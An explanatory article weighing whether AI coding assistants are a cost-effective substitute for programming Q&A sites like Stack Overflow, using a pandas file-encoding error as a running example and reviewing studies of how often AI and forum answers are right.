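# Whether generative AI tools are a cost-effective substitute for programming question-and-answer sites

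## How programmers get help from forums and from AI tools

Programming question-and-answer (Q&A) sites are public websites where programmers post questions and other people, usually unpaid, answer them. The largest is Stack Overflow, which programmers Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky opened in 2008 as a free alternative to older sites. By June 2025, its users had posted more than 24 million questions and 36 million answers.

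Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, programmers have also been able to take their questions to AI assistants. An AI assistant answers programming questions in a chat window or code editor. It runs on a large language model, a program that generates text after training on a vast body of writing and code. A coding agent is an AI assistant that can also read a project's files, run commands and tests, and change the code. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 83% of 16,664 respondents said they look for answers by searching online and 70% said they ask an AI, so at least half do both. The monthly number of new questions on Stack Overflow fell from 207,169 in March 2014 to 969 in September 2026, according to Cornelißen's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026).

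To see what each way of getting help involves, take a programmer who has a list of customer names, `customers.csv`, from an old Windows program. The programmer loads it into the language Python with pandas, a popular library for tables of data, and the program stops with this message:

`UnicodeDecodeError: 'utf-8' codec can't decode byte 0x92 in position 14: invalid start byte`

Computers store text as numbers, and an encoding is the table that matches numbers to characters. Pandas uses the UTF-8 encoding by default, but the Windows program wrote the file in an older one, Windows-1252, in which 0x92 stands for the curly apostrophe in a name like O’Brien. Naming Windows-1252 in the command that loads the file fixes the problem.

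Two other changes also remove the error message. If the programmer specifies Latin-1, an encoding similar to Windows-1252, the file loads with an invisible control character where the apostrophe should be. If the programmer tells pandas to ignore bytes it cannot decode, the apostrophe disappears. In both cases the program runs, but the names are wrong. A working answer is one that the asker has tried or checked and that solves the problem, so removing the error message is not enough.

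### Finding an archived answer

To get help from a forum, a programmer first pastes the error message into a search engine and opens a Stack Overflow page where somebody asked about the same error years ago. They can read the archived answer without creating an account or posting a new question. The question is at the top of the page, with the answers below it. Each answer has a score, which is its upvotes minus its downvotes. One answer may also have a green tick, which shows that the person who asked the question accepted it as having solved the problem.

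The programmer still has to judge whether the old problem is the same as the new one. Suppose the earlier asker's file contained the letter é, which Latin-1 and Windows-1252 store as the same number. Latin-1 solved that person's problem, so they were right to accept the answer, but Latin-1 would still corrupt the apostrophe in O’Brien.

Most visitors read and never post. Stack Overflow (2017) analyzed one day's traffic from March of that year and found that almost 95% of human page views were of question pages and about 15% of daily traffic came from logged-in users. Most developers arrived from a Google search and left once they had what they needed. Stack Overflow (2025) found a similar pattern in its survey eight years later, in which 30.9% of respondents said they had never asked, answered, voted or commented on the site, and another 37.5% said they did so less than once a year. Survey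 respondents are probably more attached to the site than the average visitor, so the true share of silent readers is likely higher.

Even among people who post, few contribute regularly, so an archive that nearly every programmer has used depends on the spare time of a small group. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) covers 926,739 users who posted at least once in the year before ChatGPT came out. About 95% of them posted fewer than ten questions and answers that year. Only 2.2% were "producers", defined as people with at least ten posts, of which 80% or more were answers.

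### Posting a new question

If no existing page answers the question, the programmer can register and ask. Stack Overflow's *Introducing the Ask Wizard* (2022) describes the form for first-time askers, which takes them through the parts of a good question one step at a time. Since March 2025, the form has also used machine-learning models to assess the draft and a language model to turn their output into suggestions, as Stack Overflow's *Question Assistant* (2025) explains. A likely suggestion here would be to add the line of code that loads the file.

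Under the system described in Stack Overflow's *Introducing Staging Ground* (2024), a newcomer's question first goes to a private area, where experienced users decide whether it is ready to post, needs minor or major changes, is off-topic, or duplicates an earlier question. Reviewers need at least 500 reputation points, the site's measure of standing. They leave comments, the asker edits the question, and it becomes public when it is ready.

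Our programmer's question would very likely fall under the rule on duplicates, because so many people have met this error. A user who thinks a question repeats an earlier one votes to close it and names the earlier question. *Why are some questions marked as duplicate?*, a help page for Stack Overflow's private Teams product, describes what happens next. The software posts a link to the earlier question as a comment. Closure normally takes several votes, but a moderator can close the question alone, as can a user with a gold badge, a mark of long service, in one of the question's subject tags. If the asker confirms that the question is a duplicate, it closes at once, according to the rules on Meta Stack Exchange, where users of Stack Overflow and its sister sites discuss how the sites work.

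A question closed as a duplicate takes no new answers. The site adds "duplicate" to its title and a banner linking to the earlier page. The closed page often stays up to direct others who may search with the same wording. The idea is that everyone benefits from having all the good answers in one place. But if the voters treat 0x92 and é as the same problem, the programmer is sent back to the Latin-1 answer. The programmer can then edit the question to make the difference clear and try to have it reopened, which means more work and more waiting.

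For most of Stack Overflow's history, users also closed questions that invited opinions, such as which of two libraries is better. But on 19 February 2026, the site began letting all users ask open-ended questions (Stack Overflow, 2026). A few days later, it released a redesign for public testing that presents recommendations and personal experience alongside questions that seek a single right answer (Stack Overflow, 2026).

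Once a question is public and open, other users can answer it. They can also comment to ask for a missing detail or correct a mistake, and these comments are often worth reading. For example, a one-line comment warning that the Latin-1 answer mangles curly apostrophes would save the programmer from that error.

Votes determine the order of the answers. Users historically needed 15 reputation points to upvote a post and 125 to downvote one, but Stack Overflow (2025) has since given newcomers a supply of "free votes". Reputation comes mostly from other people's votes. Under Stack Overflow's points table, an author earns 10 points for an upvote and 15 for an accepted answer, and the asker earns 2 for accepting it. Users can earn at most 200 points a day from votes and edits. As they gain points, they can do more on the site, including editing other people's posts and voting on closing questions.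 Much of the site's upkeep is therefore done by people whose posts others have found useful.

No money changes hands when programmers ask and answer questions on Stack Overflow. In *A Dusting of Gamification* (2018), on his blog Joel on Software, Spolsky argued that the site's points exist to thank people and show them they have made a difference. He also admitted that a downvote "feels like a slap in the face", especially when nobody explains it. Prices don't reflect this drawback of asking in public.

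The person who asked the question chooses which answer to accept, often within hours of its posting, based on their own problem. Votes come from many readers over years, though voters may not have run the code. Voters may also prefer a different answer from the accepted one. Stack Overflow gives its Populist badge to the author of an answer that scores more than double an accepted answer with a score above 10. It counted 21 users who earned the badge in February 2026, and noted that some of their answers replace outdated solutions.

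Other forums work differently. Experts Exchange, which started in 1996, has paid and free memberships, lets people earn free access by answering questions, and encourages questions that others have asked before. Reddit's programming communities each set their own rules, and their threads are more conversational. GitHub Discussions gives a software project a forum next to its code, so the people who wrote the software may answer questions about it.

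### Asking an AI assistant

On the third route, the programmer pastes the error message into a chat window, perhaps with the line of code that caused it. The model receives this message as part of one long text, along with standing instructions from the company that runs the assistant, the conversation so far, and any files that the programmer or the code editor has attached. It has no access to anything else. Unless the programmer attaches `customers.csv` or describes it, the model has only the error message, which doesn't show where the file came from.

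Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Many current models first generate intermediate reasoning, in which they can compare possible causes, and then write the reply that the programmer reads.

The probabilities come from training. Developers feed the model enormous amounts of text and adjust its many billions of internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token. They then train it further on sample answers, human ratings, and programming tasks whose results a test can score automatically. The training material includes public Q&A pages, and Stack Overflow confirms that its content helps to train and improve models in a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026).

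For a common error, much of the assistant's answer comes from the same old discussions that a search engine would have found. But the model generates new text from patterns in many pages instead of looking up one page and copying it, so it can put the programmer's own file name into the corrected line and explain the fix at whatever level the programmer asks for. The programmer can also ask a follow-up question without a second post or a reviewer.

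The same process produces errors. The model may suggest the Windows-1252 fix or the Latin-1 fix in equally confident wording, with no score or comment beside it. It may also produce a fabrication, a confident statement of something false, such as a description of a pandas option that does not exist. Every model also has a training cutoff, the date its training text ends. In 2021, pandas added `encoding_errors`, an option for handling undecodable bytes, so a model with an earlier cutoff could not have learned about it.

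Retrieval partly solves this problem. Before the model answers, software fetches documents, web pages or code and adds them to the model's input. The current pandas manual would supply the missing option regardless of the model's training cutoff. The assistant can also link to what it fetched, so the programmer can check the answer against the source. The answer may still be wrong if the search returns a poor page or the model misuses what it receives.

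Stack Overflow now has its own assistant, AI Assist, which fetches material before answering and lists the sources on cards below the reply. The company also released a server that lets outside AI tools and agents look up Stack Overflow content, at first with a limit of 100 requests a day (Stack Overflow, 2025). Programmers may therefore get answers drawn from Stack Overflow without opening the site.

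A coding agent can also test its answer. It can open `customers.csv`, inspect the bytes around position 14, change the line of code and run the program. If the run fails, the agent adds the new error message to the model's input and tries again. Many chat assistants can run short pieces of code too, but usually on the provider's computers and without the rest of the project.

How much this helps depends on what the agent checks. If it checks only that the program finishes, Latin-1 passes. If it prints the names, or the project includes a test that compares them with a correct list, the missing apostrophe shows up and the agent can fix it before the programmer sees the code. Agents are now widely used. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 66% of AI users used coding agents and 63% used chatbots.

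A question asked on a public forum leaves a page that others can read later. Kim and colleagues point out that a private exchange with an AI gets no scrutiny from a community and enters no searchable archive, so the next person with the same error cannot find it. Economists call this kind of loss an external cost because it falls on people other than the one who made the choice.

### Substitute, complement and cost-effective

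An AI assistant is a substitute for a Q&A site when a programmer uses it instead of the site, and a complement when the programmer uses the two together. For example, a programmer who takes the assistant's fix without visiting Stack Overflow is using it as a substitute, but if a question about Latin-1 encoding then leads the programmer to check the fix against an old thread there, the assistant is a complement. The same person may use an assistant both ways on the same day.

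Research on other sites has found both patterns. Kim and colleagues cite work on Wikipedia, where views and edits fell more for articles that overlapped heavily with what ChatGPT could generate. They also cite work on Reddit, where newcomers posted more in communities about factual topics after ChatGPT appeared, possibly because it helped them write. The distinction is less clear for an assistant that retrieves Stack Overflow pages, because it replaces the visit to the site but still depends on people having written the pages.

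People who switch from forums to AI tools do not necessarily save anything by it. One source of help is more cost-effective than another if it solves the same problem at a lower expected total cost, counting money, time, checking and the harm from errors. The expected cost is the average over many problems, including those where the first answer fails. By this definition, a free fix that takes ten seconds still has a high total cost if it corrupts four thousand customer names.

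Comparing forums with AI tools requires measuring four things: the chance that an answer is right, the time it takes to get a working one, the effort of checking it, and the price. For forums, each has to be measured separately for archived answers and new questions. A programmer who finds an archived answer has a page that other people may have tested and voted on for years, while one who posts a new question has to write it, get it past the reviewers and wait for a reply.

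## How often AI answers and forum answers are right

How often answers are judged right depends partly on who grades them and how. Researchers have graded answers to programming questions by reading them closely, comparing them with the accepted answer, asking another AI model to judge them, and running the code. An answer can pass by one method and fail by another, so percentages from different studies often can't be compared.

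### How researchers grade answers

Reading every answer closely is the most thorough method and the slowest. For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues spent about 216 person-hours labeling 517 ChatGPT answers sentence by sentence. They checked them against the accepted Stack Overflow answers, documentation, tutorials and blog posts. Two of them first labeled the same 20 answers separately, and their agreement was only 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They rewrote their definitions, reached 0.83 on another 20 answers, and then split the rest between them.

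Human graders also have to decide how bad a mistake must be before an answer fails. Kabir and colleagues passed an answer only if it had no errors, so a fix that worked but misused one technical term would fail.

Comparing an AI answer with the accepted one takes less work, because the asker has already chosen a correct answer. Software can do it by measuring how similar the two texts are. Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2025), in *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions*, did this on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means identical, and found cases where the score was badly misleading. One person had asked how to list the keys that have empty values in a Java table. LLaMA-2, a free model from Meta, wrote code that returned the empty values instead of the keys, but it scored 0.89 because it looked so much like the right code. Another person wanted to export a PDF with fillable text boxes from Microsoft's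 Power BI, and the accepted answer was that this is impossible. ChatGPT correctly gave the same answer and added some alternatives, but scored 0.10.

A human reader would probably catch both of these. But comparing two answers shows even a careful reader only whether they agree. If someone with a file like `customers.csv` had accepted the Latin-1 fix without noticing the missing apostrophes, an assistant's correct suggestion of Windows-1252 would count as a mismatch because the accepted answer was wrong.

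Models can grade thousands of answers, but the results depend heavily on who or what does the grading. Da Silva and colleagues had ChatGPT and LLaMA-2 rate how close the AI answers were in meaning to the accepted ones. LLaMA-2 rated 7.4% of them as having low similarity and ChatGPT rated 22.1% that way, while a researcher who checked a sample by hand found about 44%. The two models agreed with each other barely more than expected by chance.

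Those were early models, and newer judges can do better on some tasks. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) tested several judging methods on software tasks and found that they ranged from near-human to unusable, depending on the task. Judging whether code is correct seems to be among the harder tasks. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), eight models assessed 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions, and even the best, GPT-4-turbo, was often wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reviews earlier studies of code and concludes that model judges can come close to human preferences on average, but that their decisions change with the model, the task format and the prompt design.

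Running the code avoids these disputes about wording, but it requires a complete program and a test of what the program should do. Many forum answers are explanations or short fragments. A test also catches only what its author thought to check, so the Latin-1 fix can pass.

*Which is a better programming assistant?* (2023) reports an early experiment in which 44 participants worked on six programming tasks with either ChatGPT or Stack Overflow. Everyone in the ChatGPT group produced code that ran, while 6 of the 21 people in the Stack Overflow group did not. But code that runs can still be wrong, and the ChatGPT group did not score higher on every type of task. It did better on algorithm tasks, while the Stack Overflow group did better on debugging tasks, where participants had to find out what was wrong with existing code.

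### What early models got wrong

The best-known figure on AI answers to forum questions is that 52% contain errors. Kabir and colleagues found this by pasting questions from a March 2023 copy of Stack Overflow into the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The figure is now out of date, but the types of error are still useful to know.

Among the answers with errors, 54% had conceptual errors, meaning ChatGPT misunderstood the question. For example, one person asked how to use public and private access modifiers in C++, which control what other code can reach, but ChatGPT explained the benefits of hiding data. Factual errors appeared in 36%, such as links that did not exist or false claims that a function solved a problem. In 28% the code failed or gave the wrong output, and 12% misused terminology. Some answers had more than one kind of error.

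Hardly any of the faulty code had bad syntax. Of the code errors, 48% were wrong logic, 39% were a wrong or invented function or library, 11% were incomplete code, and only 2% were syntax errors. This is bad news for the reader, because a syntax error stops the program immediately and wrong logic may not. (The twelve programmers who tried to spot the errors in a later part of the study often missed them.)

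The 52% error rate would probably have been lower for the questions that programmers look up most often. Kabir and colleagues drew similar numbers of questions from the most viewed tenth of the site, the middle, and the least viewed tenth. The popular questions averaged 28,750 views and the unpopular ones 42. ChatGPT's answers were free of errors for 55% of the popular questions and 42% of the unpopular ones. Its answers were also worse for questions posted after its release. Debugging questions had slightly more wrong answers than how-to and conceptual questions, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

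To see which topics caused trouble, Da Silva and colleagues put 768 questions, half from before ChatGPT's release and half from after, to GPT-3.5 and a small version of LLaMA-2. They then read the questions where the AI answer was least like the accepted one. For GPT-3.5, 39.6% of these were about frameworks and libraries, the ready-made code that programmers build on, and 20.8% were about programming languages themselves. Among the questions where the answers were most alike, 40.5% were about languages and 23.7% were about frameworks and libraries. LLaMA-2 showed the same pattern.

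The Power BI answer was right but would have landed in the low group, so these figures are not failure rates. But the explanation is plausible. The models did well on questions about a popular, standard feature of a library, and poorly when the answer depended on an obscure feature or an unwritten convention. In one case, a user could not log in to an application with a valid password. The accepted answer was to scramble, or "hash", the password before creating the account. ChatGPT warned about the steps for creating the user but did not mention the cause.

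Some of the knowledge the models lacked was missing from the questions. Questions in the low-similarity group more often linked to outside pages, which neither model could open, and more often gave only code, without the error message or the expected output. A current assistant with retrieval can follow the links, but it can't see an error message that the programmer didn't paste.

### How newer models compare

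Few studies have tested 2026 models on forum questions. The most detailed, *When LLMs Over-Answer* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers a specialized field, hardware description languages. Engineers use these languages to write code that describes an electronic circuit, and other software turns that code into a physical chip. They may not discover a mistake until late in the design, when it is expensive to fix.

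Hu and colleagues sampled 363 of the 6,246 such questions on Stack Overflow that had accepted answers. They gave each question to one of four models, chosen at random: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, DeepSeek-V4 or Qwen3.5. The model received only the text of the question, with no retrieval. Nineteen engineers with one to three years of experience compared the AI answers with the accepted ones.

The AI answer fully covered the core of the accepted answer in 50.7% of cases, partly covered it in 41.3%, and missed it in 7.7%. Hu and colleagues do not treat incomplete coverage as error, because the accepted answer may not be the only good one. Comparing the 49% that fell short with the 52% from 2023 therefore doesn't show that the models have not improved. A closer match in the older study is the 78% of ChatGPT answers that were inconsistent with the accepted answer in some way. That comparison is also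 loose, because Kabir and colleagues counted any difference, including a different number of solutions, and covered general programming.

The engineers' main complaint was that the AI answers contained too much. They marked 65.7% of the AI answers as redundant, usually because they gave several overlapping solutions, compared with 4.4% of the human answers. They also found unnecessary background or summaries in 69.1% of the AI answers and 5.8% of the human ones. Hu and colleagues used a model to count the separate solutions and found that GPT-5.4 gave an average of 5.5 per question. Still, the engineers found the AI answer more readable for 58.3% of the questions and the human answer more readable for 35.1%.

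Redundant suggestions affect an answer's accuracy as well as its reading time. An assistant asked about `customers.csv` might suggest Windows-1252, Latin-1, and ignoring the bytes that pandas can't decode. The answer includes the correct suggestion, but the other two would damage the names in the file, and the programmer has to work out which ones they are.

The setup could have biased these results in either direction. Each answer had a label under it, so the engineers knew which was the AI's, and someone who expects an AI to ramble may be quicker to call its answer redundant. Only one engineer rated the answers to most questions, although a second person who rated a subset agreed 91.5% of the time. Nobody ran any code, because many of the answers were fragments that could not run alone. The lack of retrieval probably hurt the models, but all the questions were older than the models, so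 they may have learned the accepted answers in training.

Recent models do very well on coding tasks that are clearly defined and can be checked by running the code. *CodeAssay* (2026) gave models 185 such tasks and ran their solutions against hidden tests, with a chance to repair a first attempt. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each passed 98.9% of the tasks, compared with 87.0% for the older GPT-4o and 77.3% for GPT-4o-mini.

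People who ask for help rarely supply either. *RubberDuckBench* (Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) contains 15 questions based on comments that programmers had left on proposed code changes, and grades answers against detailed marking schemes with partial credit. Of 20 models, Grok 4 scored highest with 69.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4 with 68.5% and GPT-5 with 67.8%. None of the best models answered more than two of the 15 questions completely correctly in every trial. Part of the gap is because these models are older than the leaders in *CodeAssay*, but much of it must come from the tasks and the grading. An answer that earns two thirds of the marks might be enough for a programmer to continue working, or it might leave out a detail they need.

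### How good the accepted answers are

Most of these studies use the accepted answer as the answer key, and none checked a random sample of human answers for errors as strictly as Kabir and colleagues checked ChatGPT's. There is therefore no error rate for human answers to compare with ChatGPT's 52%. The available evidence is indirect and covers whether askers picked the best answer, whether anyone fixed the mistakes readers pointed out, and whether answers went out of date.

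For *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*, Amendola, Rulli and colleagues (2026) paid crowd workers with jobs in information technology to compare two answers to each of 184 questions. The workers saw only the text of the answers, not who wrote them or the writers' reputations. They chose the accepted answer in 66% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

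The workers also hardly agreed among themselves, scoring 0.30 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In many cases both answers may have worked, and the asker, who had the problem, was in a better position to judge than a stranger reading two short texts. The 34% mismatch rate is better read as a sign of how often there is no single best answer than as an error rate. Likewise, the AI answers that differed from the accepted one in the hardware study were not necessarily wrong.

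Reis, Maia and Dantas, in *How Close Is ChatGPT to Developer Judgment?*, found more direct evidence that good alternatives are common. They gave GPT-4.1 five human answers to each of 776 Java questions and asked it to choose the most accurate. One of the five was always the accepted answer, which also had the highest score from voters. GPT-4.1 chose it 56% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random picks. Two experienced Java programmers then rated the 343 other answers it had chosen, and judged that 235 of them solved the problem completely or needed only small changes.

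Of those 343 answers, 107 were posted after the asker had already accepted another. On one question from September 2008, the asker accepted an answer posted the same day, while GPT-4.1 preferred one from January 2017. An asker who accepts an answer within hours has little reason to check years later for a better one.

GPT-4.1 had probably already seen the answers it was judging, though. In an early version of the test, Reis and colleagues labeled the answers with their Stack Overflow IDs. For 96 of the 776 questions, the model returned the ID of an answer that was not among the five but was from the same page. Those pages were evidently in its training data, and it may also have learned which answers people preferred.

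Readers point out mistakes in accepted answers, but the answers aren't always corrected. *Human-Aligned Enhancement of Programming Answers with LLMs Guided by User Feedback* (Bappon, Roy and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which nearly a third of comments that called for an improvement led to no change. In one of the paper's examples, a reader commented that the function `getToken()` was deprecated, meaning its makers advise against using it, but the answer stayed the same for years. Stack Overflow shows only a few comments under an answer unless the reader chooses to see more, so a warning like this is easy to miss. The one-third figure doesn't mean that a third of answers are wrong, because it counts comments, and many of those are requests for a clearer explanation or faster code.

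The main study of outdated answers, *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (2019), predates the AI tools. Zhang, Wang and colleagues searched a 2017 copy of the site and found 52,177 answers with a comment containing "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date". When they checked a sample by hand, a quarter were false alarms, for example because the commenter was only predicting that a feature would disappear.

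For 58.4% of the flagged answers, the comment came within 24 hours of the answer, so the advice was probably already out of date when posted. People may also read answers most critically on the first day, which would make early flags more common. Only 20.5% of the outdated answers ever got an update. The outdated answer was the accepted one in 44.1% of cases, and Zhang and colleagues found no askers who had switched their acceptance to a newer answer. Answers about fast-changing technologies such as Android and Node.js were more likely to be flagged.

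The flagged answers were about 0.2% of the 23 million on Stack Overflow at the time, but the search could find an outdated answer only if a reader had commented on it using one of the four terms, so we can't calculate a rate for the whole site from this figure. Some of the flagged answers no longer work, while others are still useful to anyone who has the old version of the software.

### Why accepted answers flatter the forum

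The larger problem with using accepted answers as the standard for correctness is that it excludes questions that never get one. Da Silva and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both sampled only questions with an accepted answer, so the forum had already succeeded on every question, and the AI could only match it or do worse.

*ChatGPT vs LLaMA* (Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh, 2024), an earlier version of the study, shows how many questions are left out of a sample limited to those with accepted answers. In the five months before ChatGPT's release, users posted 674,425 questions on Stack Overflow. By the end of that period, about 32% had an accepted answer and 37% had no answer. For the five months after the release, the shares were 27% and 43%. Some of the later questions in each period would have been solved eventually, and some askers never return to accept an answer that worked, so the forum's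 real success rate was higher than 32%. But with so many questions unanswered, it was far below the 100% that such a sample implies.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of sample can matter. Suppose programmers post 100 new questions and 32 get an accepted answer. If GPT-3.5 answered all 100 and 48% of its answers were free of errors, as in the study by Kabir and colleagues, it would give 48 correct answers. It could then help more people than the forum, even though more than half of its answers contained errors.

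The calculation favors the AI in two ways. It leaves out forum answers that worked but were not accepted, and it assumes that the model does as well on the questions people ignored as on those they solved. Forum readers can also see from the green tick which 32 answers solved the asker's problem, but ChatGPT's users have no similar mark for the 48 of its 100 answers that are right.

The bias is smaller for a programmer who searches the archive, because a page with an accepted answer to the same problem matches the questions used in these studies. It is greatest for a programmer who is about to post a new question and doesn't know whether anyone will reply.

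How well a model would answer the questions that people left unanswered depends on why people didn't answer them. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 sites in the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow and sites about mathematics, physics and science fiction. They kept 33,916 that were at least two years old and had many views and votes, but no answers. GPT-4o answered these, and another model, o4-mini, estimated that the answers had a 51% chance of being correct on average. The researchers then removed questions that looked easy, unclear or impossible to settle, and picked 500 of the rest. The best model they tested on those 500 passed their automated screening on only 15% of questions, and passing meant only that the screening had found no fault in the answer.

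Models also fail on some of the questions that a forum leaves unanswered, but a 2024 model could apparently answer others. The 51% figure comes from one model grading another's answers, which is an imperfect method, and most of the 500 final questions were about science, not programming. Still, the people who asked those 33,916 questions had waited at least two years without an answer, so even a 50% chance of a correct one was an improvement.

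## Accuracy on new, rare and project-specific questions

AI assistants are most likely to be right about things that many people have written about in public. Thousands of pages use pandas' `encoding` option, and in training each one adjusts the model slightly toward the option's correct name and use. A fact that appears on only one page has very little effect. When somebody asks about it, the most probable next words may come from something similar and better known, so an answer about a little-known library may include an option that only pandas has.

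Some frameworks have far more written about them than others. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025), a comparison of popular and niche tools, lists more than 100,000 Stack Overflow questions for Django, a Python web framework. A small framework may have a few dozen.

There may be little public text about a piece of software because it is newer than the model's training cutoff, because few people use it, or because its code is private. Forums have trouble in all three cases too. However, a single good page, if someone has written one, is enough for a programmer who finds it with a search engine, while a model may learn very little from the same page.

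### Software newer than the training cutoff

Suppose pandas renamed its `encoding` option last month. A model trained before the change would still recommend the old name, because its training data contains only that name. Existing Stack Overflow answers would also use the old name, and the new one would appear there only after somebody hit the error, worked out the cause and posted it. That person can read the release notes and try the new version, which a model without retrieval can't do.

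*StackEval* (Shah, Genc and Araci, 2024) compared how well models answered older and newer questions from Stack Overflow and its sister sites. The older set, also called StackEval, had 925 questions from January 2018 to September 2023. The newer set, StackUnseen, covered September 2023 to May 2024. All the questions had an accepted answer with at least one upvote. The models received only the question, and a judge model compared each reply with the accepted answer. A reply was acceptable if the asker could carry on without looking for more help.

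| Model | Acceptable, older questions | Acceptable, newer questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 95.5% | 83.0% | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.5% | 76.3% | 13.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.7% | 71.6% | 19.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.0% | 61.3% | 26.7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 55.7% | 27.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.5% | 47.9% | 28.6 |

The stronger models generally lost fewer points, but the share of unacceptable replies from o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, still rose from 4.5% to 17% on the newer questions. In a separate check on 136 questions, the best judging method in the paper's main comparison agreed with human experts 84.4% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. However, every model in the table did much worse on the newer questions.

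In *Beyond Code Snippets*, Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026) compared how well models answered questions from before and after their training cutoffs. They built StackRepoQA, a dataset of 1,318 Stack Overflow questions with accepted answers, matched to 134 open-source Java projects. They put 482 of the questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and had both models score the answers out of ten against the accepted ones. Claude averaged 6.59 on questions from before its cutoff and 5.44 on later ones. GPT-4o fell from 6.97 to 5.97, and drops as large as these two would rarely occur by chance.

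Alebachew and colleagues conclude that the models did well on the older questions largely because they had memorized the answers. They found replies that matched the accepted answers almost word for word, but some of their examples are weaker evidence than the drop in performance after the cutoff. In one, the model repeated the advice to replace the Java type `int` with `Integer`, a standard fix that can be worded in few other ways. In another, about the tool WireMock, the model used the phrase "Stateful Behaviour", which is WireMock's own name for the feature and could have come from the manual.

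Memorization does no harm to a programmer whose question already has a good answer, because a search would have led to the same one. But it makes scores on old questions overstate how well a model answers new ones.

The cutoff may not explain the whole drop in either study. Programmers were already taking easier questions to ChatGPT, so the ones they still posted may have been harder. StackUnseen also includes questions about particular software versions, which StackEval doesn't. Alebachew and colleagues use a cutoff date of 20 April 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By that date, the model's training period covered most of StackUnseen, but Claude still did 13 points worse on it. Perhaps other sites had not yet had time to copy and discuss the newest pages, so the training data contained less about them.

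The study sets GPT-4o's training cutoff at 1 June 2024, which is impossible because the version it tests was released in May 2024. Any questions posted between the real cutoff and that date were new to the model but counted as old, so the true gap could be larger than the one measured.

Alebachew and colleagues also tested whether retrieval would help by letting the models search each project's source code in two ways: finding files with similar text, and following a map of which parts of the code use which others. Retrieval raised Claude's average score from 6.59 to 7.00 on questions from before the cutoff and from 5.44 to 5.68 on later ones. Without retrieval, Claude had scored 1.15 points lower on the later questions than on the earlier ones, and the 0.24-point gain recovered about a fifth of that loss.

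On questions that were actually about the matched project, retrieval lowered GPT-4o's average score from 6.93 to about 5.2 but raised Claude's from 6.54 to 6.95. The map was in a database that the models had to query in a specialized language, and Claude was better at using that language. Large projects also contain many files that are only loosely related to a question, and irrelevant material can mislead a model.

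These results are weak evidence of how well an assistant that searches the web would do. The models could search only the source code, and the answer to a question about a renamed option or a configuration setting is often in the release notes or the manual. A web search might even have found the accepted answer on Stack Overflow, which would defeat the purpose of a test of reasoning but is what a programmer wants.

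### Rarely used technology

Models answer questions about a new version of pandas more accurately once people have written about it and developers have trained new models on that writing. People may never write enough about an obscure library for this to happen.

Forums have a similar weakness. Shah and colleagues point out that popular technologies get more attention and better answers on Stack Overflow, and that voting pushes mainstream content up further. A question about a rare tool can be answered only if one of the tool's few experts sees it. Since models learn partly from Stack Overflow, they are likely to be weak on the same subjects. The best place to ask may be the tool's own forum, if it has one, where the people who wrote the tool can answer.

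There is less evidence on rare technology than on new software. Shah and colleagues report that accuracy falls as questions become more complex and niche. In the study of hardware description languages described above, 2026 models fully covered the core of the accepted answer only about half the time. But that study didn't run the same test on a popular language such as Python, so it can't show how much of the shortfall was due to the languages being rare.

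StackRepoQA seems to contradict this, since the models' scores had almost no relation to a project's popularity. But even the least popular project in the dataset had 958 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like or want to follow. None of the projects was truly obscure, so we can't infer much from this result about libraries with only a few users.

Missing knowledge seems to be part of the problem, because supplying it helps. *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (Anjum, Arshad and colleagues, 2025) summarizes DomainCodeBench, which tested ten models on 2,400 coding tasks from specialized fields. Good results on general coding did not readily carry over to these tasks, but adding context improved performance by 38%. The survey mixes up some model names elsewhere, so this figure calls for some caution. Still, it suggests that a programmer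 using a rare library could get better answers by giving the assistant the relevant pages of the manual.

Models can also avoid rare technology by recommending something else. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports* (2025) looked at which Python libraries models used in their answers to StackEval and StackUnseen questions. The median library had 3,308 GitHub stars for the older questions and 4,206 for the newer ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The paper interprets this as a sign that the models are consistent. It also means they tended to choose established libraries whatever the age of the question. Those are often a sensible choice for a new program, but recommending them doesn't help someone who has to maintain an old program that depends on a rare library.

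### Code that only the asker can see

Suppose the programmer's company loads its customer lists with its own function, `load_customers()`, which reads the encoding from a settings file. Nobody outside the company has seen the function or the file. To ask on Stack Overflow, the programmer has to reproduce the problem in a few lines that don't depend on the company's code. This can reveal the cause, but if the fault is in the settings file, the problem may not appear in the shortened code. Some employers also forbid staff to post code.

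A chat assistant given only an error message has no more information about the project than strangers on a forum do. A coding agent can open the project's files. For example, it can read a function called `load_customers()`, see that it reads a settings file, and open that file too. For project-specific questions, the human alternative to an AI tool is usually a colleague.

Researchers mostly study project-specific questions on open-source projects, because they can publish the code. RubberDuckBench takes its 15 questions from 13 of these projects, and each question refers to a particular line of code. Mohammed and colleagues used a model to help turn reviewers' comments into questions, checked the results by hand, and kept five each for Java, Python and C++. The best model tested on the benchmark earned 69.3% of the marks.

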